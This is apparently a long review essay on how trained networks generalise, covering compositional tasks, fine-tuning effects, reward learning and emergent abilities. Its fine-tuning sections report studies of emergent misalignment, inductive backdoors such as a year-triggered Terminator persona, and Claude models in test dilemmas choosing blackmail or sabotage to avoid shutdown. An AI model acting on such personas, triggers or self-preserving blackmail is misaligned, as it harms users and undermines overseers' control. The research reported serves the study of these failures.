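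A network trained on lines and waves separately gets no practice in adding the two, however many examples it sees. Variety helps only if the training examples differ from one another in the same way that the test cases differ from them. Lake and Baroni varied the meanings of words in this way but not the length of SCAN commands, and their network could handle new meanings but not longer commands.

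### Variety with the amount of data held fixed

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) compared different kinds of variety in a larger set of tasks. They listed about 7 million short programs, each a formula such as sin(x) + x with up to six operations. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from a program and had to write a program that matched all of them.

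Each training set contained a million programs. In one, the programs were spread evenly across different behaviours, measured by the shapes of their graphs. In another, they were spread across different ways of building a program. The third covered both. The table gives the percentage of test programs that each network got right on its first attempt.

| Training set spread over | Test set spread over behaviour | Test set spread over structure | Test set spread over both |
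|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Structure | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Both | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

The network trained for variety in behaviour did best on the test that matched its training and fell to about 10% on the others. The network trained for both kinds of variety stayed near 19% on all the tests, and slightly beat the network trained for variety in structure on the test that matched that network's training. Broader training therefore made performance steadier but lowered the highest score. A developer who knows exactly which problems a model will face may prefer a narrower training set.

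In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues kept whole regions of programs out of training. Accuracy was 13.1% both on familiar behaviour and on behaviour outside the training range. With unfamiliar structures, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The networks could use familiar structures to produce new behaviour, but were less accurate when the structures were new.

When the test programs came from a different distribution, the ones the networks solved were closer on average to a training program than the ones they missed. Voigt and colleagues describe this as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". The evidence doesn't establish this, because programs far from the training data may also be longer or more complicated, and so harder for any learner. Results on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, are uncertain in a similar way.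 *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) reports that its networks often solved the test puzzles closest to the training puzzles, but that nobody can confirm which test puzzles are out-of-distribution without a list of their rules.

### Longer inputs

Networks still often fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, even when the rule stays the same. In the original SCAN study, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested them on commands needing 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. It failed partly because it stopped too early, and preventing this raised its score to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48.

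According to a theory by Zhou and others, which Voigt and colleagues cite, a transformer handles longer inputs only if a procedure that works at every length is simpler for it than a shortcut tied to particular positions. Wei's adding network avoids such shortcuts by applying the same local rule at every position. A local rule is enough for column addition because each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits above it and the carry from the column to its right. The network also pushes intermediate results back to discrete values, so small errors don't build up over a million columns.

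A design that suits the task can also make a network seem to have learned more than it has. For example, a network that can copy whole rows and columns of a picture could move an unfamiliar shape perfectly without representing it as an object. A perfect score on moving unfamiliar shapes would not reveal this, but asking the network to rotate them might. For the same reason, success on longer sums doesn't show that a network would find the right rule for a task its designer had not analysed.

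### Do the results apply to large models?

Results on these tasks may not carry over to language, because each task has an exact rule, while much of language is full of exceptions. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use many more mechanisms, and that analysing even their small network took a lot of manual work. Results don't always carry over between artificial tasks, either. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed SCAN, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Networks that did well on the original did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

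The objection is weaker against the successes than against the failures. The addition network shows that training on answers alone can produce a general procedure, which is true however larger models behave. The networks that failed on "jump" had seen it in only one context, whereas web text contains common verbs in a huge number of contexts, so their failure is less informative about large models. Web text also includes many passages that introduce a new term and then use it, which may give a language model some of the practice that Lake and Baroni had to arrange deliberately, though nobody has measured how much. Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them, so we can't use their threshold to judge whether a chatbot has been trained on a wide enough variety of tasks.

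Size alone doesn't always make up for a lack of relevant training. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied Lake and Baroni's method to puzzles about moving and changing shapes. Their network, with 5.7 million weights, clearly beat the vastly larger GPT-4o and o3-mini. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models score over 90% on programming tests largely because their training data contain something close to almost every problem. Their experiment can't establish this, since they tested only small transformers and did not let them reason in steps before answering. Among these, larger networks did better on every test, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation by a constant factor. The performance gap between familiar programs and those with unfamiliar structures widened as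 the networks grew.

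## Fine-tuning on narrow data

The small networks in these experiments started with random weights and learned only from one artificial task. Fine-tuning on a single topic starts with a model already trained on a vast range of text. The effects can reach far beyond that topic, but they can also be so limited that a model learns "A is B" and then can't answer "Who or what is B?"

### From insecure code to harmful advice

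In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed or encouraged harmful aims. Some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In the version *Nature* published in 2026, the rate reached about 50% for some models.

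Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. In another control, the code had the same flaws, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The apparent purpose of the code mattered, since the assistant secretly harms the user in the original data but does what the user asked in the security class version.

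The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, but both kinds of wrong answer did, and the subtly wrong ones caused slightly more. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

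The car examples fit several rules. A model could learn to give wrong advice only about cars, to give wrong advice about everything, or to act like a malicious character. As with Reizinger's strings of a's and b's, the training loss doesn't distinguish between these rules.

Mixing ordinary conversations into narrow harmful data can keep a model from becoming malicious in general, because a generally malicious model would do badly on those conversations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on data that were half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Earlier work had found that such advice causes broad misalignment, but here only one of the six models showed a significant amount, at 18%. Changing how a model learns from the narrow data seems to help less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff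 et al., 2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a model that fit the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

### Old bird names

It can be hard to predict which rule a model will learn. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and others fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the nineteenth century" fit the training data equally well, and most people would have expected the model to learn the first.

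Another of their datasets consisted of 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and did not identify him, but the fine-tuned model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In a third experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*, with no examples of hostile behaviour. When they told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous robot in the first film, which is set in that year.

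Once a model has learned a persona, how far that persona spreads to other subjects is somewhat more predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often five models showed a trained persona on the subject used in fine-tuning and on other subjects. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results for each pair of subjects lay close to a single line, across models and fine-tuning settings. A developer could therefore use the rate on one subject to estimate the rate on another, though the estimates varied in accuracy. Some traits also spread more than others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to flatter users or invent facts showed these traits strongly on new subjects, while models trained to be "evil" showed that trait more weakly.

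### Working out what no example states

Fine-tuned models can also combine many examples to infer a fact that none of them contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is out of context because the evidence appears in training, not in the prompt.

*Connecting the Dots* gave five well-known cities random labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of how far each one was from other cities. One distance narrows a city's location to a circle, and distances from several known cities determine it. The training data contained about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. It left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of each one, since a very short distance would have revealed the hidden city's identity.

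The researchers then asked the models which city the label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training example mentioned food, so the models had connected the label to what they had learned about the city before fine-tuning.

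Even when the models could name the unknown city, they sometimes got short distances from it wrong. Their average error was 283 kilometres for known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and larger for nearer ones, perhaps because the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in training.

Results on other tasks were mixed:

- **Coins.** The model saw single flips of coins with different biases. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, a learner needs at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to the two options correctly identified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models' coins.
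- **Functions.** After training on single input–output pairs, models could usually write out a simple function such as x + 14, and even x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in pre-training text. They struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.
- **Mixtures.** Each example used one of two functions without naming it. Models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly when the researchers asked which two functions were involved.

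GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from using what it had learned in new ways. The researchers still describe this ability as unreliable, and both models are now old.

### Facts learned in one direction

Models of the same generation failed to make a much simpler inference, from "A is B" to "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 phrasings of each one. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted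 with the description.

The fine-tuning data also included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such statements can be reversed. This did not help, and neither did larger models or more data. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when the fact is in the prompt. It has learned how to reverse statements but does not apply this to facts stored in its weights.

The loss may explain this. Training on the Hawthorne sentence raises the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after the words about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Answering a question about what Hawthorne composed depends on the probability of the title after his name, which the loss on this sentence does not include.

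GPT-4 shows a similar gap on real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten tries at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

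Changing the training objective helps models with reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

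By 2026, ordinary next-token training still did not teach models to reverse facts reliably, at least in models with up to four billion weights. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small networks on 20,000 artificial facts stated in both orders, but held back the reversed form of 200. A network trained to predict the next token got almost none of these right, although it had seen nearly every other fact in both orders. A network trained to fill in hidden words got all of them right. On two datasets of invented facts in ordinary language, the fill-in method scored 60.2% and 86.4%.

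However, the fill-in method trains the model in the missing direction. The model learns to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from his title when the name is hidden, and the title from his name when the title is hidden. When Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training without ever hiding the item that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. Inside the successful models, a fact and its reverse had very different representations, as if the model had stored them as two separate entries. The method therefore supplies most of what the model had failed to infer, although the model still has to cope with a new word order.

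### Training a model's character

Developers use fine-tuning to make models honest and safe in situations they can't list in advance, so the training needs to generalise widely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how to achieve this with Claude, Anthropic's model. Its main tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in order to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

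Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Rewriting the data so that the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and expanding that data to about 85 million tokens lowered it to 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the model may have learned only how to act in that kind of dilemma.

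A different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked as well on the test. In each conversation, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should act and why. The assistant takes no action itself. The model trained on these conversations also did best on the audits.

This is good evidence of wide generalisation, though the two situations are somewhat related. Many of the users could get what they wanted by breaking norms or evading oversight, which is the same temptation the model faces in the tests. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When Claude did not finish by rewriting each answer to fit the constitution better, the same kind of conversation lowered the rate only to 19%.

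Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not appear in more realistic tests. Documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in those tests either.

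Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, not an experimental result, but some of Kutasov's results fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. In one test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The advice dataset shows that wide generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet rely on it.

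### Selecting old behaviour or teaching something new

Fine-tuning may have wide effects because it selects a behaviour that the model already learned in pre-training, or because it teaches the model something new that also affects its behaviour outside the fine-tuning data. If the first explanation is right, researchers should be able to produce the behaviour without fine-tuning, by changing the original model's internal activity.

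Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The original model therefore already had much of what it needed to act maliciously.

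Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model is unlikely to have learned a whole malicious character from this training. Similarly, reward training on a single mathematics problem can improve a model's answers to many others. Just 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training.

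Selection can't be the whole explanation, because no pre-training text said that City 50337 was Paris or that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Fine-tuning must have taught the models both facts. Once a model had linked the label to Paris, it could use everything it already knew about Paris, whereas the models had no such knowledge about Hawthorne. The functions task supports this reading, because models trained only to go from x to f(x) could also work backwards to x, despite the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could use what they had learned about inverting functions in pre-training, which doesn't help with an arbitrary pair of names.

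The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change what a model learns before fine-tuning and keep the fine-tuning the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different statements of how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values, so a developer could not have predicted each model's values from the fine-tuning data alone.

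## Imitators that exceed their teachers and learning from reward

Most training data come from people or other models, but a model can outperform these sources. A model that imitates many people can avoid mistakes that each of them makes, and a model trained by reward can improve without imitating anyone.

### Outvoting weak chess players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on written records of chess games between people. They limited the data for three models to players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. In games against the chess program Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about a 1500 level. The 1500 model did no better than the best players in its training data.

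The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses between possible outputs. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, it picks the more probable move 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The chess models did best at 0.001, where they almost always picked the most probable move.

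Picking the most probable move works like a vote among the players. Suppose three players each find the right move 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, the majority is right about 98% of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator would in effect copy a randomly chosen player on each move, so it would be right only 60% of the time.

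Voting helps only if the players make different errors. If all three make mistakes in the same positions, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, whereas 1500 players may share weaknesses that voting can't remove. The moves in the 1500 data did vary less, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that came up often.

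The model also has to generalise in the ordinary way. After about 15 moves, most games reach a position that appears nowhere else in the data, so the model cannot rely on a majority vote among players who faced it. It has to infer from other positions what players would tend to do. Even so, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

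A similar method has had less success in mathematics. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on three small language models. It raised their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but did not consistently improve their scores on the harder AIME competition. Training one of these models by reward raised its MATH-500 score by 13 points and its AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%, so reward training must do more than make a model's likely answers more likely.

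### Learning chess without human games

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win. Before each move, the program explores many continuations. It favours moves that have a high p or lead to good predicted results, but also tries moves it has rarely explored. The number of times it explores each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own.

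After each game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − sum of π × log p over all moves

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the actual result. The first part improves the network's predictions of who will win, and the second makes the network imitate the search. The next search then starts from a better network, so the teacher improves along with the pupil.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

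AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it had plenty of data, because 5,000 specialised processors generated games for it to learn from. Chess also suits this method unusually well. The rules determine who won, and because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so even its early, nearly random games could have a winner to learn from. A language model working on a hard theorem may instead fail at every attempt, which would leave it no successes to learn from.

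### Rewarding answers that a program can check

For problems with checkable answers, developers have a language model write several solutions and a program give each one a score of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares the solutions to the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

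Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after this training. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts.

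A made-up example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually solved more. On one mathematics test, a large original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written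 solutions beat its original version at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model's abilities limit what reward training can achieve.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may get a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since code has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence that the original model would have produced the same reasoning as the trained model, because it comes from solutions to only two problems.

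Critics object that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that many studies stop after a few hundred steps. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on a wider range of tasks, and limited how fast the model drifted from a reference version that they periodically reset. Their models beat the originals across a wide range of k, and solved some problems that the originals never solved in any attempt. The gains depended strongly on training time and on how good the original model was at the task.

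Pass@k is also a problematic boundary between old and new skills, because a very rare success is weak evidence of a skill. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, and AlphaZero's untrained network could have played a brilliant game by chance without knowing how to play chess. The argument by Yue and colleagues therefore depends on the original models succeeding within a realistic number of attempts.

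Making each step of a solution more reliable can also look like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training builds new reasoning in this way, by making the model more reliable at smaller tasks it can already do.

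### Combining old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters, which the model was unlikely to have seen before, and first taught it each function separately. They then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had not seen together, and longer chains than any in its reward training. The ability also transferred to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

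Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions only when it was rewarded for combining them. When they rewarded it only for applying single functions, it got better only at those. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

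In *Select and Improve* (2026), even rewarding a model for solving combined tasks failed unless it had already seen a few examples of them. The tasks were chains of small calculations. After fine-tuning that included chains of two, reward training greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without those examples, reward training brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately.

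The two results may differ because reward training needs some correct answers to reinforce. Yuan's model could start with pairs, which it may sometimes have got right by itself. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, models rarely got chains of four string functions right at first, and reward training alone left accuracy below 3%. Fine-tuning on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%, using half as many tokens as the attempt with reward training alone.

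The clearest evidence that reward can produce new procedures comes from a small transformer whose entire training history is known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first trained it to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. It had only 256 tokens, too few to write out the rule-by-rule solution to harder problems.

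Before reward training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had merged rules into one-step shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a". The earlier training contained no such steps, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The reward training did include easier problems, some of which the model could already solve, so it had some correct answers to learn from.

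Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried having the model imitate its own successful solutions. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. A successful solution may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also learns from failed solutions, where invalid steps are more common, and so makes those steps less likely.

The researchers found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model produced short solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. These shortcuts consist entirely of known rules, but much of mathematics is built from known rules too. If combining known rules counted only as using old skills, very little human learning would count as new.

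Reward training can also work by changing only a few decisions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a small model before and after reward training and found that the two versions preferred different next tokens at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choices at those positions and the original model's everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Just making the original model start its answer with "Alright" recovered 35%.

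This shows that the original model could do most of the work, but not that it could make the right decisions on its own. It scored 14.7% with its own preferred token at the same positions, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's. A chess player might also become much stronger by changing one move in 25. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be an avoidable side effect.

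### One problem and random rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Training on many other single problems also raised the score. One was to find the wind's speed from its pressure on a sail, and the model could already do nearly all of it before training. The answer key for that problem was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 instead of 12.7.

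The training data contained only one problem, but the model attempted it 1,024 times at every training step. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for over a thousand more steps. Eventually its solutions to the training problem became a mixture of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

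Much of the improvement came from fixing the format. The original model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that training the model only to vary its output more, with no reward, raised its score by 27 points. Training on some problems, including the one about the sail, brought clear gains beyond better formatting. The effect was much smaller in a Llama model, which improved from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

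In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random. This raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Even rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the skill must have come from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code, without running it. The original model used code in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of its other answers. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers.

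Random rewards might strengthen a habit because the GRPO algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, but it can reach the lower one. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

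Others blame contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, random and other faulty rewards brought little or no gain. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems.

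Mao and colleagues tested correct and random rewards on versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once training had moved on to selected, task-focused data, random rewards could also produce large gains. These large gains often came from the best of many runs, and the average gains were much smaller. In one comparison, a version from this last stage gained 13.7 points on average and 43.5 points in its best run.

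Latent skill therefore explains these gains well, but that doesn't mean reward can only bring out skills a model already has. Random rewards contain no information for building a new skill, and a single easy problem contains very little. AlphaZero's rewards were informative and came from millions of different positions. The information in the reward also made a difference in the OLMo experiment, where at one stage correct rewards worked and random ones mostly didn't. A model's score before training is also a poor guide to what reward can achieve. Two OLMo versions both started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

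### Finding the first success

Learning from reward answers one part of the ceiling argument, Sutton's objection that pure imitation provides no way to tell which new ideas are good. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person has written, and the rules of chess determine whether a move wins even if no person would have played it. This works only where someone can build a reliable check.

The harder limit is that the model can learn only from solutions it tries. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%, and nearly all its work on that problem is wasted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning produce no reward to learn from.

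Pre-training still matters, because it determines which solutions a model is likely to try. Easier problems can extend that range, as they did for the string-rewriting model, and so can a few worked examples of combining skills. But progress can remain uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reward to train models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than in training and arrangements of operations they had not seen. However, some arrangements stayed hard even when the calculation had no more levels than ones the models could do.

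## Abilities that appear as models grow

Larger language models usually have a lower loss, and the improvement is smooth enough to predict. Performance on particular tasks can improve less predictably. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

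Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion weights to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion weights, without the changes the developers had suggested.

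These results seemed to show that training data alone does not limit what a model can learn. Many developers trained their small and large models on the same amount of text, so the larger models had not seen more examples, yet they could do tasks on which the smaller ones only guessed. Wei and colleagues also noted that pre-training did not explicitly include the tasks.

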